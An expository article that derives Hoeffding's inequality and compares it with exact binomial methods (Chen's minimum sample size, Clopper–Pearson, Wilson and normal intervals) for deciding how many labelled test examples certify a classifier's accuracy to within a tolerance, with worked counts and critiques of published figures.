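# How many labelled test examples it takes to certify a classifier's accuracy: Hoeffding's inequality and its tighter alternatives

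## What does it mean to certify an accuracy within a tolerance?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right. Evaluators can't observe that share over every input the classifier will ever meet, so they estimate it with a test set of examples that weren't used to build the classifier. People label each example with the correct answer, and evaluators count how often the classifier agrees. A second test set of the same size would give a slightly different count.

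The number of examples someone must label to make that variation acceptably small determines the labelling budget, and the price of a label varies enormously. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that retests a model after every change. It assumes two seconds a label, so that two to four engineers can produce 30,000 to 60,000 labels in a working day. By contrast, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) puts the cost of CUAD, a collection of 510 contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, at around $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a contract. The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies that submit AI-enabled medical devices for approval to state their uncertainty, as *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and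 colleagues, 2026) notes.

The usual label count comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages that does not depend on how accurate the classifier is. Tighter methods take accuracy into account and can require far fewer labels when the classifier is good. The running example is a classifier that is right about 95% of the time. Its owner wants to state its accuracy to within one percentage point in either direction, with 95% confidence.

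### The set-up

The target is a classifier's accuracy over a population, such as all the emails a company will receive, each paired with its correct category, rather than its accuracy on one fixed list of questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology draws this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). The evaluator fixes the classifier first, then draws n test examples from the population independently, so that no draw affects any other. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in this model. The order matters just as much, because if someone adjusts the classifier after looking at the test answers, its score on them is no longer a fair sample of its behaviour on new inputs. Related examples and wrong labels also invalidate this set-up,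 and more labels of the same kind need not fix the problem.

Each test example has a correctness indicator Z, which is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The true accuracy p is the probability that Z = 1, which is also the mean of Z. The measured accuracy p̂ is the average of Z over the n test examples, so 9,480 right out of 10,000 gives p̂ = 0.948. Many authors count errors instead and work with 1 − p, which doesn't change the mathematics.

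The indicator has a convenient variance. Since Z can only be 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, so the mean of Z² is also p, and the variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). Knowing the accuracy therefore means knowing the variance. Hsu (2023), in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, takes the remaining step. The number of errors among n independent draws follows a binomial distribution, the distribution of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, with variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n divides its standard deviation by n, which leaves

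standard error of p̂ = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is the typical distance between measured and true accuracy. With n = 10,000 labelled examples, it is √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points, for a classifier that is right half the time, and √(0.0475/10,000) ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22 points, for one that is right 95% of the time. The second error is less than half the first because counts vary less when nearly every outcome is the same, as with a coin that nearly always lands heads.

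The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many labels. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, applies this to the worst case, p = 0.5. One standard error falls to 0.01 at 2,500 examples, and two standard errors fall to 0.01 at 10,000, which the chapter gives as the rough count for 95% confidence. For the 95%-accurate classifier, two standard errors at 10,000 examples are only 0.44 points, which is more precise than a one-point tolerance requires.

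### What the 95% is a probability of

Certifying an accuracy within a tolerance ε means reporting the interval p̂ ± ε, where p̂ is the measured accuracy, from a procedure whose interval misses the true accuracy p with probability at most δ. The tolerance is the largest acceptable gap between p̂ and p, and δ is called the failure probability. The running example has ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

That probability is only over the draw of test examples, because the true accuracy p is fixed for a given classifier and population. Suppose the owner repeatedly labels 1,000 new examples and reports p̂ ± 0.01 each time. If p is 95%, the standard error is about 0.69 points, and roughly one test set in eight would put p̂ more than a point away from p. The interval's coverage is the share of draws in which it contains p. Here it is about 87%, so 1,000 labels are too few. A procedure is valid if its coverage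 is at least 1 − δ for every possible p, since the evaluator does not know the true value.

Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, defined this idea formally. He asked whether, once the data have given the limits 1 and 2, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies between them. His answer was "obviously in the negative", because the true value is a constant that either lies there or does not. He compared the statistician to the organiser of a game of chance, who cannot control how the gambler bets but has arranged for the bank to win with the same probability whatever the bet. The gambler's bet stands for the unknown true value. The 5% limit on errors also holds on average across different problems, so a firm that certifies a thousand unrelated classifiers by valid 95% procedures should expect no more than about fifty of its intervals to be wrong, though it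 will not know which.

Readers often take a computed 95% confidence interval to have a 95% probability of containing the true value. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports this misreading in every population that researchers have studied, including people with long experience. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that computing an interval that does have this probability takes a further assumption, a prior distribution over the possible values. The certificates discussed here don't use a prior.

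### One side or two, tolerance or width

Published label counts for what looks like the same task can differ by a factor of four or more, partly because sources use different conventions.

A one-sided claim limits the error in one direction, such as "the accuracy is at least 94%". This may be enough for a hospital that will deploy a classifier only if its accuracy is above some threshold. The running example is two-sided because its owner wants to rule out both overstating and understating the accuracy by more than one percentage point. Langford shows that two one-sided bounds, each with failure probability δ, combine into a two-sided bound with failure probability 2δ. A two-sided claim built this way with a 5% failure probability therefore needs a 2.5% failure probability on each side.

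*Generalization in Classification* mistakenly uses the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality to find how many test examples keep the measured error within 0.01 of the true error with 95% confidence, which is a two-sided requirement. It gets roughly 15,000, but the two-sided form gives 18,445, about 23% more. The percentage difference shrinks as δ does. Renggli and colleagues also use the one-sided form, for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, and get "more than 46K"; the two-sided form gives about 49,500.

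The other convention is whether ε means the interval's half-width or its full width. The running example uses the half-width, so the interval is p̂ ± 0.01 and its full width is 0.02. The software package *confidence-planner* (2023) also uses the half-width, with a worked example that asks for a "radius" of 0.05. *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2012), which deals with classifying biological samples by their spectra, uses the full width. It finds that a width under 0.10, for classifiers scoring between 0.90 and 0.95, already takes 3 to 5½ times as many test samples as its field typically has. A width of 0.10 and a radius of 0.05 are the same precision, but putting 0.10 into a formula for the half-width gives about a quarter of the labels needed, because the count grows as 1/ε².

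A single paper sometimes mixes the two conventions. Renggli and colleagues describe ε as "the length" of the confidence interval, but their formula treats it as the distance from the estimate to one end. Someone who took the description literally and wanted a two-sided interval of total length 0.01 would need about 198,000 labels by Hoeffding's inequality, not 46,000.

### Guarantees and approximations

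The textbook chapter's figure of 10,000 relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper). Under this theorem, the distribution of an average of n independent draws approaches a normal, bell-shaped distribution as n grows. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, which gives the interval p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), often called the Wald interval. Because the theorem describes only the limit, the interval's actual coverage at any particular n may be above or below 95%.

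Bowyer and colleagues measured the gap between nominal and actual coverage by simulation. They drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 80,000 test sets of 3 to 100 questions, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time.

That is an average over all accuracies, and coverage is lower for good classifiers. At a true accuracy of 95% and n = 100, the binomial distribution gives a coverage of only about 88%. Most of the misses overestimate the accuracy. In nearly 12% of draws the classifier makes two errors or fewer and the whole interval lies above 95%, while in under half a percent of draws the whole interval lies below it. A classifier that gets all 100 right receives the interval 100% ± 0, which no finite test set can justify. Langford made the same complaint twenty years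 earlier and called the method a relic of times when computing power was scarce.

None of this rules out the approximation at the sizes in the running example, and Bowyer and colleagues consider it appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples. But a certificate needs a finite-sample guarantee, meaning coverage of at least 1 − δ at the actual n, and the approximation doesn't provide one. Hoeffding's inequality does, and so does the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Clopper–Pearson interval as guaranteed to cover but conservative, meaning that its coverage usually exceeds the stated level and the interval is wider than necessary.

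Intervals with the same confidence level can differ a good deal in width. Langford gives the example of a classifier that makes 38 errors on 100 test examples. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's square-root formula puts the true error rate between 0.26 and 0.50, and the exact binomial calculation puts it between 0.30 and 0.47. Both intervals are valid, but the second is about 30% narrower and needs no extra labels.

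### Planning a count and computing an interval

Langford's two intervals come after the labelling, when the number of errors is known. A budget has to come before it. Chen (2007), in *Exact Computation of Minimum Sample Size for Estimation of Binomial Parameters*, states the planning problem precisely: find the smallest n such that

Pr(|p̂ − p| < ε) > 1 − δ for every p between a and b,

where a and b express what the planner already knows about the accuracy. With no knowledge at all, the range runs from 0 to 1. The range is necessary because the standard error depends on p, which is the very thing the labels are meant to reveal. "About 95%" is a belief, perhaps from an earlier test or a similar model, and the planner has to turn it into limits, such as "at least 90%". If the true accuracy lies outside them, the guarantee lapses.

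An interval computed afterwards needs no such belief, but the evaluator cannot set its width in advance. If the owner of the 95% classifier labels 1,000 examples and finds 950 correct, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 93.5% to 96.3%. This interval is valid at 95% confidence, but it misses the specification because it extends 1.5 points below the measured accuracy and 1.3 points above it.

The owner can use a guess about the accuracy to choose the number of labels, then compute an exact interval from the results, which is valid even if the guess was wrong. Suppose the owner expects 95% and budgets 2,000 labels for a tolerance of ± 1 point, but the classifier scores 85%. The exact interval then extends about 1.6 points each way, compared with about one point if the classifier had scored 95%.

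## How many labels does Hoeffding's inequality ask for?

Hoeffding's inequality solves the planning problem for the widest possible range, an accuracy anywhere between 0 and 1, so the evaluator needs no prior belief about the classifier. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published it in 1963, in a paper that his collected works reprint as *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1994). For n independent test examples it gives

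Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²),

where exp(x) is e raised to the power x. The right-hand side contains the number of labels and the tolerance, and nothing about the classifier.

### Deriving the bound

The proof takes one direction of error first, the chance that the measured accuracy overstates the true accuracy by ε or more. It starts from Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and averages 2, it can be 10 or more at most a fifth of the time, because otherwise those large values alone would pull the average above 2. In general, for a non-negative quantity W and a positive threshold c,

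Pr(W ≥ c) ≤ E[W]/c,

where E[W] is the average of W over the random draw. The error p̂ − p can be negative, so the proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential of it. For any t > 0, the error reaches ε exactly when exp(tn(p̂ − p)) reaches exp(tnε), which gives

Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−tnε) · E[exp(tn(p̂ − p))].

The exponential helps because n(p̂ − p) is a sum of n terms Z − p, one for each test example, and the exponential of a sum is a product. The draws are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, and it is enough to bound a single factor, E[exp(t(Z − p))]. This technique is usually named after Herman Chernoff, who published it in 1952, but *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) traces it back to a 1927 textbook by S. N. Bernstein.

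Hoeffding's lemma bounds the single factor. For any Z between 0 and 1 with mean p,

E[exp(t(Z − p))] ≤ exp(t²/8).

A correctness indicator equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so E[exp(tZ)] is exactly 1 − p + p·exp(t). For a score that can also take values in between, that expression is an upper limit, because the exponential curve lies below the straight line joining its values at 0 and 1. In both cases the logarithm of the factor is at most

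H(t) = −tp + ln(1 − p + p·exp(t)).

The second derivative of H is q(1 − q), where q = p·exp(t)/(1 − p + p·exp(t)) is between 0 and 1. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) bounds it using the inequality 4uv ≤ (u + v)². Setting u = q and v = 1 − q gives q(1 − q) ≤ 1/4. Since H and its slope are both zero at t = 0 and its second derivative is at most 1/4, H cannot exceed t²/8, which proves the lemma.

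Multiplying the n factors together gives, for every t > 0,

Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−tnε + nt²/8).

The inequality holds for every positive t, so we can choose the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is t = 4ε, which makes the exponent −4nε² + 2nε² = −2nε². The same argument applied to 1 − Z, which also lies between 0 and 1, gives the same bound on the chance of understating the accuracy by ε or more. The chance of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most the sum of the two bounds, which gives the factor of 2.

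### From the bound to a label count

The evaluator wants the right-hand side to be at most δ. Dividing by 2, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

In the running example, ln(2/0.05) = ln 40 ≈ 3.6889 and 2ε² = 0.0002, so n must be at least 18,444.4, which rounds up to 18,445 labelled examples.

| Tolerance ε | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 265 | 381 |
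| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 | 1,521 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 | 6,623 | 9,502 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 | 38,005 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 | 3,800,452 |

The tolerance ε affects n much more than the confidence level does. Halving ε, for example from 0.02 to 0.01, quadruples n, and dividing it by ten multiplies n by a hundred. One exercise in *Generalization in Classification* is to find the sample size needed to estimate a classifier's error to within 0.0001 with probability above 99.9%. The answer is about 380 million.

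Raising the confidence level takes comparatively few extra labels because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Dividing δ by ten adds ln(10)/(2ε²) labels whatever its starting value, or about 11,500 labels at ε = 0.01. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence divides the allowed probability of a wrong certificate by fifty and requires about twice as many labels.

One person could produce 18,445 labels in a little over ten hours at two seconds a label, the rate that Renggli and colleagues assume. At the CUAD price of nearly $4,000 a contract, labelling the same number of contracts would cost about $72 million.

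The formula can also be solved for the tolerance, which is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for n labels at confidence 1 − δ. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) uses this for a language model that has to rank the better of two answers above the worse one. A model that ranks 720 of 1,000 pairs correctly gets an interval of 0.72 ± 0.043. For the 10,000 labels in the earlier example, the half-width is 1.36 percentage points, which is wider than the one-point specification.

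### Chebyshev's count

Chebyshev's inequality is an older route to a guaranteed count. It is Markov's inequality applied to the squared error (p̂ − p)² instead of to an exponential. The average squared error is the variance of p̂, which is p(1 − p)/n, and p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4. Therefore

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ p(1 − p)/(nε²) ≤ 1/(4nε²),

and the count is n ≥ 1/(4ε²δ). For the running example this is 50,000 labels, 2.7 times Hoeffding's count. Chen lists the same formula under Bernoulli's name.

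The gap widens quickly as δ shrinks, because Chebyshev's count grows in proportion to 1/δ. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, Chebyshev's inequality requires 2.5 million labels and Hoeffding's requires 38,005. Hoeffding's count is smaller whenever δ is below about 0.23, which covers any confidence level an evaluator would want to report.

Chebyshev's inequality has one advantage over Hoeffding's, which is that it uses the variance. If the owner knows that the accuracy is at least 95%, then p(1 − p) is at most 0.0475 and Chebyshev's count falls to 9,500, about half of Hoeffding's 18,445. Hoeffding's count doesn't change because its formula doesn't include the variance.

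### Why published counts differ

Part of the difference arises because *Generalization in Classification* and Renggli and colleagues both use the one-sided form. For any δ, this form needs ln(2)/(2ε²) fewer labels than the two-sided form, which is 3,466 fewer at ε = 0.01.

The textbook chapter compares its 15,000 labels with the 10,000 from the normal approximation and judges the two numbers "not so far apart". The extra labels for the two-sided count change that conclusion, because they bring the total to 84% above 10,000.

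Some published numbers also cover more than one model. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the main table of Renggli and colleagues lists 40,355 labels, compared with 26,492 in the table above. Their count is one-sided and covers 32 models tested on the same examples.

Other guides don't use Hoeffding's inequality. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends n = z²m(1 − m)/ε², where m is the expected accuracy, ε is the tolerance, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. This is the normal approximation solved for n. For an expected accuracy of 80% and a tolerance of five points, it gives 246 labelled examples.

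| Published count | Source | ε | δ | Basis | Two-sided Hoeffding count, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 15,000 | *Generalization in Classification* | 0.01 | 0.05 | Hoeffding, one-sided | 18,445 |
| more than 46,000 | Renggli and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Hoeffding, one-sided | 49,518 |
| 40,355 | Renggli and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.01 | Hoeffding, one-sided, 32 models | 26,492 |
| 738 | Li | 0.05 | 0.05 | Hoeffding, two-sided | 738 |
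| 246 | *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* | 0.05 | 0.05 | normal approximation at 80% accuracy | 738 |

### What the bound does not use

The last two rows have the same tolerance and confidence, yet one count is three times the other. The reason is easier to see with Hoeffding's count written in the same form as the normal approximation:

Hoeffding: n = 2 ln(2/δ) × 0.25/ε²

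Normal approximation: n = z² × p(1 − p)/ε²

At 80% accuracy, Hoeffding's formula gives 3.0 times as many labels as the normal approximation. A factor of 1.56 comes from ignoring the variance of the correctness indicator, since the formula uses 0.25 where the approximation uses the variance, 0.16. The remaining factor of 1.92 comes from using 2 ln(40) = 7.38 where the approximation uses 1.96² = 3.84. This ignores the shape of the binomial tail, meaning how quickly the probability of an estimation error falls as the error gets larger.

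The proof of Hoeffding's lemma removes the variance by replacing the second derivative q(1 − q), which equals the indicator's variance p(1 − p) at t = 0, with 1/4. This makes almost no difference for a classifier that is right half the time. For the 95%-accurate classifier with ε = 0.01, t runs only from 0 to 0.04 and q(1 − q) stays between 0.045 and 0.048, so 1/4 is more than five times too large.

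Hoeffding's 1963 paper also contains a stronger bound that depends on p, as Maurer and Pontil (2009) note in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. The commonly used version does not depend on p, and they object that it gives every classifier an equally wide interval for a given number of labels. With 10,000 labels, a classifier that gets 5,000 right and one that gets 9,990 right both receive ± 1.36 points. The second interval runs from 98.5% to 101.3%, even though accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

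The proof loses the shape of the tail earlier, when it applies Markov's inequality. The probability being bounded counts 1 for every test set whose error reaches ε and 0 for every other. Markov's inequality replaces these values with an exponential curve, which is above 1 for test sets beyond the threshold and above 0 for those short of it. *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004) points out that the rest of the proof of the stronger bound is exact, so refining the later steps could not recover the loss. It also shows that Hoeffding's bounds are the best possible among those that multiply together one factor per example. Improving on them means giving up that product form, which nobody did until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted a missing factor. This factor is roughly inversely proportional to the number of standard errors between p and p + ε, but it involves a constant that Talagrand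 did not specify, so it can't be used to calculate a label count.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more labels than necessary even at 50% accuracy, where ignoring the variance makes no difference. With 18,445 labels, one percentage point is 2.7 standard errors, and the measured accuracy misses by more than that in about 0.7% of draws, compared with the 5% that the owner was willing to accept. For the 95%-accurate classifier, one point is 6.2 standard errors and the chance of a miss is around one in a billion, so the owner has far more confidence than the certificate states.

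### Why evaluators still use it

Much of the appeal of Hoeffding's inequality is its convenience. Anyone with a calculator can work out the count, whereas finding the exact minimum takes a computer search. Chen puts that minimum at 9,651 for the running example when nothing is known about the accuracy. The formula also needs no guess about the accuracy, so the ± 1 point margin still holds if the classifier turns out to score 70% instead of 95%.

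The other advantage is that the inequality does not require 0/1 data. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, in which each variable has its own known range and the variables need not share a distribution. If every score lies between a and b, the count becomes

n ≥ (b − a)² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

Suppose graders rate a chatbot's answers from 1 to 5 and the evaluator wants the average rating to within 0.04. The range is 4, so the tolerance is 1% of the range and the evaluator again needs 18,445 labels. Li makes the general point that the count depends only on the tolerance as a fraction of the range. Binomial calculations do not apply directly to such ratings, but Bentkus gives a partial substitute for scores between 0 and 1. The chance that their total reaches a given whole number is at most e ≈ 2.72 times the chance that a binomial total with the same mean does.

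The range of the scores has to be known in advance, and some scores have no fixed range. Li's example is the difference between the log-probabilities that a language model assigns to two answers, which can be extremely large when one answer contains a rare word. An evaluator can clip such scores to a fixed interval, but the certificate then covers the average of the clipped scores. A wider interval clips fewer scores, but the number of labels needed grows with the square of the interval's width.

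## How many labels are needed when nothing is known about the accuracy?

By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 labels are enough to measure any classifier's accuracy to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Chen's minimum of 9,651 gives the same guarantee for every accuracy between 0 and 1, because it is calculated from the binomial distribution itself instead of from a bound on it.

### Finding the exact minimum

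For a given n and accuracy p, a computer can add up the binomial probabilities of all test results within one percentage point of p. The sum is the coverage at that p. Chen proved that checking a finite list of values of p is enough to choose n. Textbooks had long dismissed this way of choosing n because p is unknown and could take infinitely many values.

With n = 9,651, the interval p̂ ± 0.01 contains p when the number of correct answers is less than 96.51 away from its expected value, np. As p rises, this range moves up, and the set of whole numbers in it changes only when one of its ends passes a whole number. Between two such changes the coverage can't fall and then rise, so its lowest value is at one of the changes, where p is exactly 0.01 away from some fraction k/n. Accuracies of p and 1 − p have the same coverage, so only about half of these points need checking, which takes at most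 n + 2 sums.

The program starts at n = 2 and raises n until the lowest of these sums exceeds 1 − δ. To save time, it uses each sum to bound its neighbour and recalculates only when the bound becomes too loose. Chen computed counts for many tolerances and confidence levels in a few hours.

The required counts at ε = 0.01 are all one more than a multiple of 50, because the window is 2nε = n/50 wide. At 9,650 labels the window is exactly 193 wide and can hold as few as 192 whole numbers, since Chen doesn't count an error of exactly one point as a success. One more label guarantees 193 whole numbers, and the worst-case coverage jumps from 94.94% to 95.05%. The coverage then falls slowly until the next jump, and at 9,700 labels it is again just below 95%. Every count from 9,701 upwards works, so 9,701 is the safer number to plan for.

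| δ (ε = 0.01) | Normal approximation | Exact minimum (Chen) | Hoeffding | Hoeffding ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9,604 | 9,651 | 18,445 | 1.91 |
| 0.01 | 16,588 | 16,601 | 26,492 | 1.60 |
| 0.001 | 27,069 | 27,101 | 38,005 | 1.40 |

The normal approximation with p = 0.5, its worst case, gives a count within 50 labels of the exact answer in every row. With 9,604 labels, the worst-case coverage is 94.99%. Chen warns that coverage can fall far short of the stated confidence when the planner uses the approximation and assumes that p is close to 0. By symmetry, the same applies when p is assumed to be close to 1. Without such an assumption, accuracies near 50% determine the count, and the approximation is good there.

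The tolerance hardly affects how many times more labels Hoeffding requires. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding requires 1.83 times as many labels for a tolerance of ten points (185 against 101) and 1.92 times as many for a tolerance of a tenth of a point (1,844,440 against 960,501).

### The missing factor

The ratio in the last column falls as δ shrinks because Hoeffding's inequality omits a factor that matters less and less. For a classifier that is right half the time, let x be the number of standard errors in the tolerance, which is 2ε√n. Hoeffding's bound on the chance of a miss is then

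2·exp(−x²/2),

while the true chance, for large x, is close to

2·exp(−x²/2) / (x√(2π)).

The divisor x√(2π) has the same form as the factor that Talagrand restored in 1995. At x = 1.96 the true chance of a miss is 5% and Hoeffding's bound is 29%, which is 5.9 times as high. At x = 3.29 the true chance is 0.1% and the bound is 0.89%, which is 8.9 times as high.

The overstatement therefore gets worse as δ shrinks, but the number of extra labels needed to offset it grows slowly. Each additional label multiplies Hoeffding's bound by exp(−2ε²), so cutting the bound by a factor f takes ln(f)/(2ε²) labels. At ε = 0.01, a factor of 5.9 takes about 8,800 labels and a factor of 8.9 takes about 10,900. Over the same range of δ, the exact minimum rises from 9,651 to 27,101, so the extra labels become a smaller share of the total.

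Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, give a formula for the ratio. They study software that estimates the probabilities inside an unknown random system by simulating it many times, which is the same statistical problem as estimating an accuracy. As the tolerance shrinks, the ratio of Hoeffding's count to the count from a near-exact interval tends to

2 ln(2/δ)/z²,

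where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves δ/2 in each tail of a normal distribution. They prove that this is always above 1 and falls towards 1 as δ goes to 0. The fall is slow. Even at δ = one in a billion, Hoeffding's inequality still asks for about 15% more labels than necessary.

Bounds that use the variance don't help here. Bennett's inequality, for example, needs an upper limit on the variance, and when nothing is known about the accuracy, the only available limit is 1/4. Meggendorfer and colleagues show that with this limit, Bennett's inequality requires more labels than Hoeffding's at ordinary confidence levels. In the running example, it requires 18,689.

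### The Clopper–Pearson interval

Once the labels are collected, the exact method that matches Chen's count is the interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It contains the accuracies that could plausibly have produced the observed result.

Suppose the classifier gets 1,900 of 2,000 examples right. The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting 1,900 or more right, and the upper limit is the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting 1,900 or fewer right. These limits are 93.95% and 95.91%, which are 1.05 points below and 0.91 points above the measured 95%.

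The interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time at every n. It lies entirely above the true accuracy only when the score is so high that a classifier with that accuracy would score as high or higher less than 2.5% of the time. Such scores have a total probability of at most 2.5%. The same holds for intervals entirely below the true accuracy, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%. It is usually below 5% because scores are whole numbers, so the probability in each tail is rarely exactly 2.5%.

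No one has to search for the limits by trial and error, because the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1, gives them directly. For K correct answers out of n, where K is neither 0 nor n,

lower limit = the δ/2 quantile of Beta(K, n − K + 1)

upper limit = the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Beta(K + 1, n − K).

The link can be seen by drawing n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and counting each one below p as a correct answer. At least K answers are correct exactly when the K-th smallest number is below p, and the K-th smallest of n such numbers follows Beta(K, n − K + 1). In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 1900, 101) and BETA.INV(0.975, 1901, 100) return the two limits above.

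Meggendorfer and colleagues found that a method another team published in 2023 was the Clopper–Pearson interval with the allowed failure probability set to δ/n instead of δ. This change makes the interval more than twice as wide at 2,000 examples, for no benefit.

Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, describe two refinements that are shorter and still exact. The Blyth–Still–Casella interval divides δ unevenly between the two tails to get the shortest interval. Blaker's method ranks possible scores by how compatible they are with each accuracy, and it sometimes returns two separate intervals instead of one. Meggendorfer and colleagues judge the gains from such methods to be slight, and it is hard to work backwards from these methods to a label count.

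### Exact intervals against Hoeffding's

For the same 1,900 out of 2,000, Hoeffding's interval runs from 91.96% to 98.04%, about three times the width of the exact Clopper–Pearson interval. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that the Clopper–Pearson interval lies inside Hoeffding's at every score and sample size.

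Let h = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) be Hoeffding's half-width. If a classifier's true accuracy is p̂ + h, the upper end of Hoeffding's interval, then by Hoeffding's inequality its chance of scoring p̂ or lower is at most exp(−2nh²) = δ/2. The upper Clopper–Pearson limit is the accuracy at which that chance is exactly δ/2. Since the chance falls as the true accuracy rises, this limit can't be above p̂ + h. The same argument, applied to the chance of scoring p̂ or higher, shows that the lower limit can't be below p̂ − h.

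The result also means that Hoeffding's count is always enough labels for the exact interval. With 18,445 labels, both Clopper–Pearson limits are within a point of the measured accuracy, whatever that accuracy is. An evaluator who has already published a Hoeffding interval can replace it with the exact one from the same data without ever having to widen the claim.

Langford argued in 2005 that machine-learning researchers should adopt the exact calculation as their standard way of reporting test results. He framed it as the test set bound, which is the largest true error rate at which the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed is at least δ. Hoeffding's square-root formula follows from loosening this bound twice, first by replacing the binomial tail with an exponential bound and then by replacing the exponent with a simpler, smaller one.

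Langford also describes the bound as a game between a learner and a sceptical verifier. The learner commits to a classifier, then the verifier draws the test examples and uses the bound to decide what to believe about the classifier's accuracy. The bound does not depend on how the learner built the classifier, so it applies equally to a decision tree and a neural network.

Langford trained decision trees on thirteen public datasets and compared the exact interval for each with the usual two-standard-deviation interval. Some of the usual intervals extended below an error rate of 0 or above 1, and some had zero width because the tree had made no test errors. Kääriäinen and Langford (2005), in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, give "0.9 ± 0.3" and "1.00 ± 0.0" as examples of the accuracy reports that result. The first allows an accuracy of 120%, but they consider the second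 worse because it is overconfident.

### Normal and Wilson intervals

The normal (Wald) interval has two sources of error. The binomial distribution isn't quite normal, and the formula estimates the standard error from the measured accuracy, so a lucky score makes the interval too short.

The effect persists at sample sizes that seem large enough. For a classifier that is 95% accurate, 2,000 labels give the nominal 95% interval a coverage of about 94.7%. The misses are still lopsided, with the whole interval above the true accuracy in about 3.3% of draws and below it in about 2.0%. Someone relying on the interval to rule out an overstated accuracy therefore has a third more risk than the nominal 2.5%. This shortfall is modest and wouldn't matter for many purposes, but the method gives no sign of when it becomes large.

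Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. It keeps the normal approximation but works out the standard error from each candidate accuracy p instead of from the measured one. The interval consists of every p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, whose two solutions are the limits:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

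The interval is centred slightly nearer to 50% than p̂ is, which counteracts the lopsidedness. For 1,900 correct out of 2,000, the limits are 93.96% and 95.87%, compared with 94.04% and 95.96% for the normal interval. For 100 correct out of 100, the interval runs from 96.3% to 100%, whereas the normal interval has zero width.

Wilson's interval doesn't guarantee coverage of 1 − δ. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that it reaches that level only on average over all accuracies, and that its coverage can be far lower for very accurate classifiers. If the true accuracy is 99.9825% and the evaluator labels 1,000 examples, a single error makes the interval exclude the true accuracy. About 16% of samples contain at least one error, so coverage is about 84%.

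The usual repair is a continuity correction, which widens the acceptable gap between p̂ and p by half an example, or 1/(2n), because scores move in whole steps while the normal curve is smooth. For the same 1,900 out of 2,000, it gives 93.93% to 95.89%. Meggendorfer and colleagues, relying on earlier literature, list the corrected interval among the methods with guaranteed coverage. The guarantee very nearly holds. At an accuracy of 99.9948% with 1,000 labels, the interval misses the true accuracy whenever the classifier makes an error, so its coverage is 94.93%, just under 95%. The shortfall is too small to affect how many labels are needed, but Clopper–Pearson always reaches 95% and is no harder to compute.

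### How the intervals compare as planning tools

Meggendorfer and colleagues also worked out label counts for the three main methods they compare (Hoeffding, corrected Wilson and Clopper–Pearson). They proved that each interval is widest when half the answers are correct, except for trivially small samples in Wilson's case. A planner who knows nothing about the accuracy can therefore find the count by adding labels until the interval is narrow enough in that case.

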